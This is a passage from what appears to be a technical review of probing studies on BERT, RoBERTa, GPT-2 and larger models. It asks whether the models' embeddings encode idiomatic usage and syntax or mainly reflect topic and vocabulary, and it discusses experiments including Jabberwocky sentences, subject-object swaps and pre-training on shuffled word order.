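Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher acknowledge that testing on new topics therefore resembles testing on new expressions. They note that the two are not identical, because their topics depend on every word in the sentence. That is true, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from new topics and how much from new expressions.

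Testing a probe on a new expression could by itself cause a large drop in AUC. In the Shapley study, Nedumpozhimana and colleagues trained probes on one expression at a time, using BERT's last layer. Averaged over the 26 expressions, the AUC was 0.95 on new sentences with the same expression and 0.71 on sentences with other expressions. This drop of 0.24 is more than twice the topic gap at the same layer (0.11). The comparison is rough because the single-expression probes had only 14 to 97 sentences available, and changing the expression usually changes the topic too.

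The expression itself also helps predict the label. In the same data, "find one's feet" is idiomatic in 91% of its sentences and "see stars" in 8%. Based on the published counts for the 26 expressions, a classifier that scored each sentence only by its expression's share of idiomatic sentences would have an AUC of 0.80. That is higher than GloVe's 0.775 on seen topics, although the figures are not strictly comparable because each topic contains only some of the expressions.

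GloVe's score is therefore poor evidence of how much topic contributes. A GloVe probe can recognise "whistle" and "stars", and could learn how often each expression is idiomatic. This shortcut would work on a seen topic and largely fail on an unseen one, producing a gap even if the probe made no use of the context's subject matter.

### Tests on unfamiliar expressions

Some studies avoid the shortcut by using different expressions for training and testing. Klubička and colleagues trained probes on 21 VNIC expressions and tested them on seven others. They chose training expressions that share verbs, such as "blow the whistle" and "blow one's top", so that the probes would be less likely to treat a particular verb as a sign of an idiom. The GloVe probe reached an AUC of 0.749 and the BERT probe 0.841. With randomly chosen test expressions, the scores were 0.772 and 0.852.

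These scores are higher than those on unseen topics, where GloVe scored 0.657 and BERT's last layer 0.729. One likely reason is that the probes trained on a wide range of expressions and topics at once. Part of the loss in topic-aware probing may therefore come from narrow training data rather than a lack of general information in the embeddings.

But holding out expressions doesn't remove differences between them. By Nedumpozhimana and colleagues' counts, 56 of the 123 literal sentences for the seven test expressions use "see stars". A probe that gave low scores to sentences about stars would do well even if it couldn't tell idiomatic from literal uses of any single expression. Calculating the AUC for each expression and averaging the results would solve this problem.

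Klubička and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether the norm of a sentence vector indicates idiomatic use. A probe given only the norm scored at chance, although idiomatic sentences had slightly smaller norms on average. Deleting half of the 768 numbers in BERT's sentence vectors could raise the AUC from 0.841 to 0.867. They suspect this is because the dataset is small, does not control for sentence length and contains some labels that appear to be wrong.

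*Does BERT Understand Idioms?* (Tan and Jiang, 2021) used a much larger dataset, MAGPIE, which has 1,756 expressions in more than 50,000 contexts. No expression occurred in both the training and the test data. The probe received only the vectors of the expression's own words.

| Classifier | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always "idiomatic" | 68.8% |
| GloVe | 82.1% |
| BERT, input vectors | 81.3% |
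| BERT, last layer | 91.7% |

GloVe had no access to the context here, so its 82.1% cannot come from the topic of the sentence. The probe must have learned which kinds of words tend to occur in idioms. BERT's last layer scores about ten points higher because self-attention has added information about the context to the expression's vectors.

The improvement was on literal sentences. The probe on BERT's input vectors misclassified 653 of 1,511 literal uses as idioms, while the probe on the last layer misclassified 165. Errors on idiomatic sentences rose slightly, from 245 to 264 out of 3,329. Tan and Jiang suggest that BERT detects when the context is similar in meaning to the literal words of the expression. If so, BERT uses the relation that Feldman and Peng described, and this form of topic information transfers to unfamiliar expressions. The experiment does not rule out grammatical cues.

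Detecting an idiom is also easier than representing what it means. In a second test, Tan and Jiang ranked several hundred candidate phrases by how similar their vectors were to the vector of an idiom in context, then checked the rank of the correct paraphrase. BERT's mean reciprocal rank was 0.163, about what it would be if the correct paraphrase always ranked sixth, compared with 0.013 for random ranking. Klubička and colleagues report a similar conclusion from Garcia and colleagues (2021), that models may detect that a noun compound is idiomatic without representing that its parts are harder to replace with similar words.

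### Attention to idioms

*How Are Idioms Processed Inside Transformer Language Models?* (2023) compares words in idioms with the same words in literal sentences, such as "bush" in "Don't beat around the bush" and "There's a small bush in the garden". The study covers 838 idioms and three BERT-family models. In every layer, a word inside an idiom received less attention from the other words in the sentence than the same word did in a literal sentence. The word's vectors in the two sentences also grew further apart in deeper layers.

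The study takes this as support for the theory that idioms function as single units, loosely connected to the rest of the sentence. A topic mismatch could produce the same result, because "garden" is more closely related to "bush" than any word in the idiomatic sentence is. The two sentences differ in almost everything except the target word, so comparing them cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

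In *Attention on Multiword Expressions*, Zaitova, Hirak and colleagues (2025) examined how fine-tuning changes attention to idioms. They fine-tuned 24-layer BERT-type models in six languages on four tasks, including classifying sentences by topic and labelling grammatical relations. In English, the three layers that gave idioms the most attention were the same before and after training on topics. The layer that gave idioms the most attention stayed the same in four of the six languages after training on topics, and in four after training on grammatical relations.

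A model that handled idioms mainly through topic might be expected to change more when trained to classify topics. This is weak evidence against that idea, however, because the topic task had only 701 training sentences, compared with at least 5,000 for grammatical relations. The amount of attention an idiom receives also does not show what information the model takes from it.

### Separating topic, expression and usage

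A better experiment would vary topic and expression independently. The researcher would first remove the words of the expression from each sentence, so that the topic model sorted sentences by their context alone. They would then select expressions that have both idiomatic and literal uses in several topics. They could train a probe on some of these expressions in one topic and test it on four sets of new sentences. The AUC scores below are invented to show how to interpret the results.

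| Test sentences | Same topic | New topic |
|---|---|---|
| Same expressions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| New expressions | 0.80 | 0.78 |

In this example, a new topic lowers the score by 0.02 or 0.03 and a new expression lowers it by 0.09 or 0.10, so most of the original gap would have come from the expressions. Scores would need to be calculated within each expression, because otherwise differences in how often expressions are idiomatic could still raise the probe's scores.

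This design would still not show whether the probe detects a mismatch between the expression and its context. For that, each topic needs sentences in which the literal meaning fits and sentences in which it doesn't, for both kinds of use:

| Use | Football context | Banking context |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | "The referee blew the whistle on the stroke of full time." | "The auditor blew the whistle on the trading floor to start the fire drill." |
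| Idiomatic | "The referee blew the whistle on match-fixing at the club." | "The auditor blew the whistle on fraud at the bank." |

All four sentences contain "blew the whistle on", and neither the topic nor its fit with whistles predicts whether the phrase is literal or idiomatic. Words for wrongdoing are still a cue, so some of the literal sentences should also mention fraud. VNIC has too few literal sentences for such a test. MAGPIE is large enough to supply more, but some combinations of topic and meaning are rare, such as an auditor blowing a real whistle, and a researcher would probably have to write many of these by hand.

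## Testing for syntax when vocabulary cannot help

Vocabulary and grammar usually indicate the same answer in ordinary sentences, so researchers have also tested probes on sentences whose vocabulary is useless or misleading, for example by replacing words with nonsense or swapping the subject and object. Much of this work concerns the structural probe, which is designed to recover a sentence's whole grammatical tree from its word vectors.

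### The structural probe

In a dependency tree, every word except the topmost is linked to the word it depends on. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Store" comes right before "was" but is four links away from it, while "chef" is one link away, because the chef is the one who had no food.

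Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether a simple transformation of a model's word vectors reproduces these distances. Their probe is a matrix B, the same for every sentence, that turns each word's vector h into a new vector Bh. Training adjusts B until, for every pair of words in a sentence,

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

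The left side is the squared straight-line distance between the two new vectors. In "Dogs chase small cats", "dogs" and "cats" depend on "chase", and "small" depends on "cats". Suppose B places "chase" at (0, 0, 0), "dogs" at (1, 0, 0), "cats" at (0, 1, 0) and "small" at (0, 1, 1).

| Pair | Positions apart in the sentence | Links in the tree | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs, chase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
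| chase, cats | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| small, cats | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| chase, small | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| dogs, cats | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| dogs, small | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The fit is perfect because each link has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, and the squared lengths of perpendicular steps add up. With enough dimensions, the same construction works for any tree.

To get a tree from the distances, Hewitt and Manning connect all the words using the links with the smallest total distance. In this example, those links are the three pairs at distance 1. The main score is the percentage of true links that the probe recovers, regardless of their direction or grammatical type. Linking each word to the next would recover two of the three links here, since it would attach "chase" to "small" instead of "cats".

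The table shows results on Wall Street Journal text. The last column is the rank correlation between predicted and true distances.

| Source of the distances | Links recovered | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 |
| ELMo word vectors without context | 26.8% | 0.44 |
| The same vectors after an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 |
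| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 |

The probe needs only a small part of the embedding. Giving Bh more than 64 or 128 dimensions did not improve the trees. Hewitt and Manning concluded that the models' vectors implicitly contain entire syntax trees.

### How word meaning could produce the same tree

Adjectives usually depend on nouns, "the" usually depends on a noun that soon follows, and the subject of "operated" is more likely to be "surgeon" than "baker". In "The surgeon who taught the baker operated", a probe could find the right subject by choosing the noun most related in topic to the verb. This rule would give the wrong subject in "The baker who taught the surgeon operated", but such sentences are rare in a newspaper corpus.

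Vocabulary alone doesn't produce good trees, since a probe on ELMo's context-free vectors recovers fewer links than a simple chain. But those vectors contain no information about position, and a probe on BERT can combine position with word meaning. A second version of Hewitt and Manning's probe predicts how deep each word is in the tree. With the context-free vectors, it identified the topmost word in 54.3% of sentences, compared with 88.0% for BERT-base. Word vectors alone help with this task because the topmost word is usually a verb, and a vector can indicate which words are verbs.

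### Jabberwocky sentences

Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky" keeps English grammar but consists largely of invented words. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, built test sentences the same way. They replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in sentences from an annotated corpus of web text with pseudowords, which look like English words but have no meaning. The list of pseudowords had 1,361 forms, including regular plurals and verb endings, and each replacement matched the original word's grammatical form. "Dogs chase small cats" might become "Flonds snube prask drells". Words such as "the" and "of" stayed in place, and each sentence's syntax tree did not change, so a probe that relied only on syntax should have scored the same on the new sentences.

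They trained two kinds of probe on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They scored the structural probe by the correlation between its predicted distances and the true ones. The perceptron probe, from *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020), learns distances that yield the correct tree instead of trying to match every distance, and they scored it by the percentage of links it recovered.

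Every score was lower on the nonsense sentences. The perceptron probe's score dropped by an average of 15.4 percentage points across the three models, though with BERT it still beat a baseline of fastText vectors plus position information by 20.4 points. The structural probe's baseline always predicts the most common links for a sentence of a given length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037 (53%), and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017 (77%). GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 obtained by linking each word to the next.

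The percentages make the structural probe's losses look larger than they are. Because the baseline ignores the words, it scores the same on both sets of sentences, so BERT's correlation must have fallen by only 0.041. BERT's lead over the baseline was already small because guessing from sentence length works well. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees without directions or labels, and some are much more common than others.

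Hall Maudslay and Cotterell concluded that the probes use semantic cues, so their scores are not evidence that a model encodes syntax. They did not claim that the models lack syntax. But the drop may also have happened because the pseudowords were new to the language models as well as to the probes. BERT has to split a word like "snube" into pieces that it has rarely or never seen together, which could make all the information in the embeddings, including syntax, less reliable. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell recommend training probes on Jabberwocky sentences too, but they had too few pseudowords to do so.

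### Nonsense made of real words

Using real words in implausible combinations avoids the problem of unfamiliar vocabulary. Gulordava and colleagues (2018) had already tried this on recurrent networks. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) recounts that the networks could still predict whether a verb should be singular or plural when the sentence made no sense.

In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to probes by replacing a third or two thirds of the words in Wall Street Journal sentences. Each new word had to occur elsewhere with the same part of speech, the same relation to the word it depends on, and the same kinds of dependents. In one sentence, a Dutch publishing group became a "Dutch snaking group".

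Their linear probes tested for constituents, the nested phrases that make up a sentence. In one task, the probe used the vectors of two words to predict the type of the smallest phrase containing both. In "Dogs chase small cats", this is a noun phrase for "small" and "cats" and a verb phrase for "chase" and "cats". In another task, chunking, the probe predicted the type of the shortest phrase around a word and the word's position in it. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy and its lead over a copy of BERT with random weights, both in percentage points.

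| Words replaced in training / test text | Smallest shared phrase | Lead | Chunking | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 84.4 | 26.5 | 90.7 | 38.7 |
| One third / one third | 78.9 | 26.2 | 86.1 | 33.4 |
| Two thirds / two thirds | 73.7 | 25.2 | 81.5 | 31.3 |
| Two thirds / none | 78.6 | 29.5 | 85.3 | 30.1 |

Replacing two thirds of the words lowered RoBERTa's score on the first task by 10.7 points and the random-weight model's by 9.4. Most of RoBERTa's drop therefore reflects a harder task, and the benefit of pre-training hardly changed. On chunking, however, RoBERTa lost 9.2 points and the random-weight model only 1.8, so the trained model did benefit from text that made sense.

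Arps and colleagues offer two explanations for the drops. The probes may still use meaning, or some of the altered sentences may be ungrammatical as well as nonsensical. The second explanation is plausible, since one altered sentence begins "Mr. Vinken is growth without".

They also recovered complete trees from RoBERTa with an F1 score of 82.6 on the original text, compared with 51.4 for the random-weight model. They concluded that a linear probe can recover such trees even from nonsense. This is good evidence that the probes don't depend on topic, but weaker evidence that they don't depend on vocabulary, because the replacement method preserves each word's usual grammatical behaviour. For example, "snaking" can still be recognisable as a word that modifies nouns.

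Arps and colleagues suggest that syntax and meaning are in different neurons (individual entries of the vectors), because probes trained on original text and probes trained on altered text gave the most weight to different neurons. However, almost any 20–30% of the neurons were enough for full accuracy on chunking. With so much duplication, two probes could rely on different neurons while using the same information.

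### Swapping the subject and the object

A test can also use misleading vocabulary, which is stricter than using nonsense. The words "chef", "chopped" and "onion" are enough to guess who did the chopping, so a probe that labels each noun as subject or object will be right about "The chef chopped the onion" even if the embeddings contain no information about word order.

*When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald, 2022) tests BERT and GPT-2 on sentences such as "The onion chopped the chef", which swaps the subject and object of "The chef chopped the onion". A probe that uses only the words will still label "chef" as the subject, so it will get both nouns wrong.

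The embeddings mostly reflected the words themselves in the early layers, but word order was crucial to how the later layers represented nouns in unexpected roles. Earlier studies had found that language models were surprisingly insensitive to word order, but Papadimitriou and colleagues point out that those studies mainly used typical sentences, where order is often redundant.

A probe that labels both versions correctly must have access to word order, but how much syntax it needs depends on the sentence. For a simple active sentence, identifying the noun before the verb is enough. This rule fails for the passive "The onion was chopped by the chef", where the noun before the verb names the thing being chopped.

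### Do BERT's layers follow a pipeline?

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* claims that BERT's layers process text in the same sequence of stages as traditional language software: first parts of speech, then parsing, names, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

The swapping experiment complicates the idea that syntax comes before meaning. In early layers, the best clue to a noun's grammatical role was the meaning of the word, and word order became decisive only later. The two findings can both be true, since the meaning of a single word is different from the meaning of a sentence, but "syntax first, then semantics" is too simple a summary. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) also questioned the claim, in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*

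The distance between words may explain part of the sequence. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) found that deeper layers were better at recovering links between distant words. They also cite *Derivational Probing* (2025) for evidence that BERT builds trees from the bottom up, starting with small phrases. A part of speech belongs to a single word, while coreference often connects words that are far apart. Coreference might appear in later layers because it needs more context rather than because it concerns meaning. Comparing syntactic and semantic tasks that link equally distant words would help separate the two explanations.

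### Structural probes on larger models

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) applied structural probes to Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, which have about 20 times as many parameters as BERT-large. It also used the polar probe, which adds the direction and type of each syntactic link and was introduced in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024).

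The probes did worse when linked words were far apart or deep in the syntax tree, but how predictable the words were from context made little difference. Diego-Simón and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes might generalise better to nonsense than to long or deeply nested sentences. This is consistent with the Jabberwocky results, because an unexpected but familiar word is easier for a model to represent than an invented one.

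Diego-Simón and colleagues also generated sentences from a small vocabulary, such as "The mouse by the cat moves". Cats and mice both move, so word meaning doesn't identify the subject. The probes often linked the verb to "cat" as well as "mouse", and made more errors than correct parses. Even in sentences with no second noun, such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words between subject and verb reduced accuracy by about 40 percentage points. A probe that cannot rely on vocabulary may therefore rely on closeness instead of syntax. The researchers note that most links in the training data join neighbouring words, which could cause this bias even if the model's embeddings contain the correct tree.

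Vigneaux and colleagues examined 42 types of grammatical link separately in five models. The largest, GPT-J, has 6 billion parameters, but the probe recovered fewer links from it (78.3%) than from BERT-base (81.5%). A probe on a model trained on shuffled text recovered only 9.3%.

Fixed phrases such as "as well as" were among the easiest links to recover, and links between a main clause and a clause beginning with "because" were among the hardest. Distance explained much of the difference. The other important factor was the diversity of the heads, the words on which others depend:

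H = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ Σᵧ Z(x, y) p(y)

Here p(x) is how often word x is the head, and Z(x, y) is the similarity of two words' vectors, from 0 to 1. If a type of link has two equally common heads, H is 1 bit when their similarity is 0 and 0.15 bits when it is 0.8. In BERT, each extra bit of H was associated with an 8-point drop in the share of links recovered, after allowing for distance. In the other four models, the drops were 6 to 8 points.

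Vigneaux and colleagues interpret this as a limit on abstraction, since a fully abstract representation of "subject of" should work equally well for all verbs. The result suggests that vocabulary still matters in larger models, but it is a correlation across 42 types of link. Links with diverse heads may also be harder for other reasons, for example because they join whole clauses.

Holding a word constant gives more direct evidence. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) measured the probe distance between a question word and the subject of an embedded clause in 13 models. In all 13, the distance was larger for finite clauses ("What did you expect that Anna would read?") than for infinitival ones ("What did you expect Anna to read?"), even when the main verb was the same. The verb's meaning therefore cannot explain the difference, although small words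 such as "that" and "to" still could.

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) compared 32 open-weight models. They found that the syntactic information probes recovered from a model did not predict how well it did on targeted tests of English syntax.

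## What pre-training learns from co-occurrence and from word order

Removing word order from the training text is a direct way to test whether a model needs it to learn what its embeddings contain. Probing a finished model cannot show this. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa on sentences with their words shuffled. The model lost only a few points on standard benchmarks, and its scores on several syntactic probes hardly fell. This is partly because knowing the topic helps a model predict masked words, and shuffling preserves the topic.

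### Why predicting a hidden word rewards topic knowledge

Suppose every text is about either surgery or football, with equal probability, and "scalpel" makes up 1% of the words in surgery texts and never occurs in football texts. With no context, the probability that a hidden word is "scalpel" is 0.5%. If "surgeon" is ten times as common in surgery texts as in football texts, seeing it once raises the probability that the text is about surgery to 10/11 and the probability of "scalpel" to 0.91%. If the hidden word is "scalpel", the loss falls from 7.6 bits to 6.8. A second clue of the same strength, such as "nurse", lowers it to 6.7.

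Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Deep de Finetti*, state this more generally. A sequence of words is exchangeable if reordering it does not change its probability. According to de Finetti's theorem, such a sequence behaves as if someone first drew a hidden quantity θ, here the mixture of topics, and then drew each word independently from it. The best prediction is then

p(word | visible words) = ∫ p(word | θ) p(θ | visible words) dθ

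so a model that predicts perfectly behaves as if it inferred the topics first. Real text is not exchangeable, because grammar depends on order, but Zhang and colleagues argue that it comes close where topic is concerned. The equation holds for models that predict the next word and for models that fill in blanks. A next-word model updates its estimate of θ at every word, whereas a masked model uses one estimate for all the blanks in a text.

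The theorem concerns predictions, not internal vectors, so Zhang and colleagues also ran probes. They fitted latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a topic model that treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of word probabilities. They then trained a linear probe to predict each document's LDA mixture from a language model's vector for that document. The table shows how often the probe's top topic, out of 20, matched LDA's.

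| Model | Parameters | Wikipedia articles | Newsgroup posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 86.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 88.5% | 62.4% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 87.3% | 62.6% |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 84.9% | 56.3% |
| BERT-large | 336 million | 85.4% | 55.2% |
| GPT-2 with random weights | 124 million | 58.1% | 27.3% |

Training adds about 30 points to GPT-2's score, but a model with over 50 times as many parameters scores about the same as the trained GPT-2. Broad topic, at least as LDA defines it, is therefore easy to learn. Early layers encode it about as well as late ones.

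Zhang and colleagues also trained small models on artificial documents with no word order. A probe on word vectors trained specifically for the topic task did as well as or better than probes on the language models, so the probes may have been learning the topics themselves rather than reading them from the models. To check this, the researchers tested each model on documents from unrelated topic models. The next-word model's probes did well only on the kind of documents the model had trained on, so its training had mattered. The contrast was weaker for the small BERT.

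### What embeddings and attention learn from topics alone

Li, Li and Risteski (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure*, worked out where a transformer can store this knowledge. They assume T topics of v words each, with no word in more than one topic. Each document mixes τ topics, and each position is filled by picking one of those topics at random and then one of its words, so word order carries no information. The transformer has a single layer and lacks some standard parts, such as residual connections. It is trained to fill in masked words using a squared-error loss, which is easier to analyse than the usual one.

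In the first case, only the word vectors can change, and every word receives equal attention. Li and colleagues prove that at the optimum, a word's inner product with the words of its own topic exceeds its inner product with those of any other topic, on average, by

1 / (v × g)

where g is the share of words that masking leaves unchanged. With BERT's masking rates, g is 0.865, and with ten words per topic the difference is 0.116.

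This result does not guarantee that different words from the same topic have similar vectors. The average for a word's own topic includes the word's product with itself, so vectors in which each word resembles only itself are also optimal. The proof assumes infinitely long documents, in which the visible words have exactly the same frequencies as the hidden ones, so a model can copy those frequencies without learning that "surgeon" and "scalpel" belong to the same topic.

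In the second case, the word vectors stay fixed, with a separate dimension for each word, and training changes the value matrix. This matrix sets how much each visible word raises the score of each candidate for the blank. Li and colleagues add a slight penalty on large weights, which removes the ambiguity. The squares of ten weights of 0.116 add up to 0.13, while the square of a single weight of 1.16 is 1.34, so the penalty is smaller when the weight is spread evenly over the topic's words. "Surgeon" then raises the score of "scalpel" as much as its own.

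The third result is that, with the value matrix fixed at this optimum, words of the same topic should receive more attention on average than words of other topics. With BERT's masking rates, the lower bound on the ratio of same-topic to different-topic attention is about 0.58 × (τ − 1), or 5.8 for a document with τ = 11 topics. This figure is illustrative because the proof covers only the limit in which the number of topics grows indefinitely.

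Training the value matrix before the attention weights is a simplification, but actual training looked similar. In experiments with ten topics, the value matrix grew during the first 400 steps, and attention changed only afterwards. Attention changes later because it depends on the product of two matrices that both start near zero, and each receives only small updates until the other has grown.

Li and colleagues then checked models trained on real text, using 100 LDA topics from Wikipedia and only the words most typical of each topic. In BERT, two words from the same topic had 1.21 times the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction) of two words from different topics, and 1.32 times the attention. The ratios for RoBERTa were 6.44 and 1.40. Both ratios were 1.00 in a BERT with random weights. The similarity ratio depends on the baseline, so RoBERTa's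 higher value doesn't show that it relies on topic more than BERT does. For example, similarities of 0.46 and 0.38 differ by 0.08 and have a ratio of 1.2, while 0.095 and 0.015 also differ by 0.08 but have a ratio of 6.3.

These proofs show that topic alone can produce organised embeddings and attention. But the artificial documents contain nothing else to learn, so the proofs cannot establish how much of a real model's success comes from topic.

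### Training RoBERTa on shuffled sentences

Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base from scratch on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia, after moving every word in each sentence to a new position. "The committee approved the annual budget" might become "budget the annual committee the approved". In other versions, they kept chunks of two, three or four words together and shuffled the chunks, as in "annual budget the committee approved the". They compared these models with three controls:

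- A model trained on words drawn at random from the whole corpus according to their frequency, with names kept whole. This text has no word order and no information about which words occur together.
- A model trained on natural text but without position vectors.
- A model with random weights and no pre-training.

They then fine-tuned every model on data with normal word order, using GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and PAWS, in which the model must decide whether two sentences with nearly the same words are paraphrases. For the GLUE tasks in the table, the model must decide whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), whether one sentence follows from another (RTE and MNLI), whether a review is positive (SST-2), or whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC). Scores are percentages of correct answers.

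| Pre-training | QNLI | RTE | SST-2 | MRPC | MNLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text | 92.5 | 73.6 | 93.8 | 89.1 | 86.1 | 94.5 |
| Shuffled chunks of four | 91.7 | 70.9 | 92.5 | 86.9 | 83.8 | 94.3 |
| Shuffled chunks of three | 91.6 | 69.8 | 92.0 | 86.2 | 83.8 | 94.0 |
| Shuffled chunks of two | 90.5 | 70.0 | 91.8 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 93.5 |
| Shuffled words | 89.1 | 68.5 | 90.4 | 86.1 | 82.6 | 89.7 |
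| Natural text, no positions | 77.6 | 54.8 | 83.2 | 72.8 | 63.4 | 57.2 |
| Randomly drawn words | 66.9 | 53.7 | 83.2 | 70.6 | 71.9 | 58.6 |
| None (random weights) | 62.2 | 53.0 | 82.0 | 70.3 | 65.7 | 56.6 |

Pre-training on shuffled words lowered scores by an average of 3.3 points across the accuracy-based tasks. That average includes a duplicate-question task where the loss was at most 0.3 points. On the six tasks in the table, shuffled text produced 72% to 89% of the improvement over random weights that natural text did. GLUE also includes CoLA, a test of grammatical acceptability, but its scores varied too much between runs to be informative. The natural-text model's correlation with human judgments was 52 on a scale to 100, with a standard deviation of 21.

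The model pre-trained on randomly drawn words scored 18 points lower on average than the one pre-trained on natural text. The shuffled corpus contains the same kinds of words, but it also preserves which words occur in the same sentence, in groups as well as in pairs. Sinha and colleagues call this higher-order co-occurrence and conclude that it largely explains why masked-word training works so well. On their account, pre-training provides a good starting point for fine-tuning without having to teach the model syntax.

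That conclusion depends on what the benchmarks require. When the researchers also shuffled the fine-tuning data, accuracy on normal sentences fell noticeably on every task except QNLI and the duplicate-question task, so the models had been learning some word order during fine-tuning. Word order can also be redundant with the words themselves. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) used a language model to put scrambled sentences back in a likely order, which removed most of the drop in GLUE performance. Sinha and colleagues anticipate this argument. They could reply that a model might guess that a chef chopped an onion, but syntax is about the order a sentence actually has, not the most likely one.

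### What the probes found in the shuffled models

Sinha and colleagues ran the ten standard probing tasks on the last layer of each model. The results separate the contributions of co-occurrence and word order more clearly than GLUE results do.

| Task | Randomly drawn words | Shuffled words | Shuffled chunks of four | Natural text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 86.7 | 88.3 | 92.9 | 78.9 |
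| Word content | 36.6 | 64.0 | 57.8 | 31.8 |
| Tree depth | 32.5 | 40.2 | 40.1 | 36.0 |
| Top constituents | 61.5 | 70.9 | 72.5 | 78.3 |
| Bigram shift | 57.4 | 58.4 | 76.1 | 81.8 |
| Tense | 68.5 | 87.9 | 88.3 | 87.8 |
| Subject number | 71.3 | 83.5 | 85.7 | 85.1 |
| Object number | 66.6 | 83.4 | 83.0 | 75.9 |
| Odd-word-out | 50.1 | 56.5 | 58.9 | 58.4 |
| Coordination inversion | 56.3 | 57.0 | 61.3 | 70.9 |

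Co-occurrence adds 19 points on tense, and natural word order adds nothing. Verbs in one sentence usually share a tense, so a model can learn from shuffled text which verb forms go together. On bigram shift, co-occurrence adds one point and natural order adds another 23. Training on text shuffled in chunks of four words recovers most of that gain, which confirms that the task needs little more than local word patterns. It recovers only about a third of the gain on coordination inversion, where the order of whole clauses matters. The tasks that averaged word vectors could not solve are therefore largely the same ones that models do worse on after training on shuffled text. The model trained on natural text scores low on word content and object number, but this may be specific to the last layer, where BERT also loses surface information.

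The probes for grammatical trees are harder to trust. On Wall Street Journal text, a probe with hidden layers recovered 87.0% of links from the natural-text model, 79.4% from the model trained on shuffled words, and 80.1% from the model trained on randomly drawn words, which could not have learned any syntax. The probe was trained on almost 40,000 parsed sentences in normal order, so it could easily have learned English syntax itself.

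Natural word order made more difference in tests without a trained probe. Sinha and colleagues masked a verb and compared the probabilities that each model gave to its singular and plural forms. On a balanced set of Wikipedia sentences with a distracting noun between subject and verb, the model pre-trained on natural text was correct 91.2% of the time, compared with 66.9% for the model trained on text shuffled in chunks of four words and 59.0% for the model trained on individually shuffled words. Guessing would give 50%. On constructed pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the scores were 88.1%, 70.7% and 70.7%. A third set, with nonsensical sentences, showed little difference, but the scores there were very noisy. Pre-training on natural word order therefore taught RoBERTa syntax that it could not learn from shuffled text, even though this knowledge barely improved its scores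 on most of the benchmarks.

### How word order leaked into the shuffled text

The model without position vectors did far worse than the one trained on shuffled words, which is puzzling because position should be useless in shuffled text. Position does help a model identify which words belong to the same sentence when several sentences share an input. But that doesn't fully explain the gap, because Sinha and colleagues also trained a model on words shuffled across the whole input, and it still did much better than the one without positions.

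Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, explain this by showing that the shuffled text still contained information about order. They identify three sources:

- Sinha and colleagues shuffled words before splitting them into pieces. The pieces of "flightless" therefore stayed side by side and in order, and the model could learn that neighbouring positions are related.
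- Some original neighbours stay together by chance. In a completely random shuffle of n words, any given pair does so with probability 1/n, which is 25% for a four-word sentence and 4% for one of 25 words.
- Sentence length is related to vocabulary. "Thank" often occurs in short sentences, so a word in twentieth position is less likely to be "thank", whatever the order of the other words.

To close these leaks, Ravishankar and colleagues trained much smaller versions of RoBERTa on 100,000 sentences from books. They compared the models' learned position vectors, since a model that has learned something about distance should have related vectors for positions a given distance apart. Shuffling words before splitting them into pieces produced clear patterns of this kind. Shuffling the pieces after splitting weakened the patterns but did not remove them. The patterns disappeared when the researchers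 drew every piece at random from the whole corpus, and returned when they drew the words of short and long sentences from different distributions. The patterns that survived the stricter shuffle therefore reflected, at least partly, information about sentence length, which is far less than knowledge of English word order.

The small models were not suitable for fine-tuning, so it remains unknown how much of the original GLUE result depended on the leaks. The researchers also trained probes on the full-size models to judge which of two words came first. With 10,000 training examples, accuracy was 80.4% for the model trained on natural text, 71.8% for the one trained on shuffled words and 50.2% for the one without positions. The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest because the test sentences were in normal order and a probe could get positions directly from the position vectors. Probing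 a copy of the model with random weights would show how well that strategy works.

Their stronger argument comes from fine-tuning the original full-size models on harder benchmarks. In COPA, the model picks the more likely cause or effect. BoolQ and ReCoRD test reading comprehension. In WiC, the model decides whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, and in WSC and WinoGrande, it works out who or what a phrase refers to.

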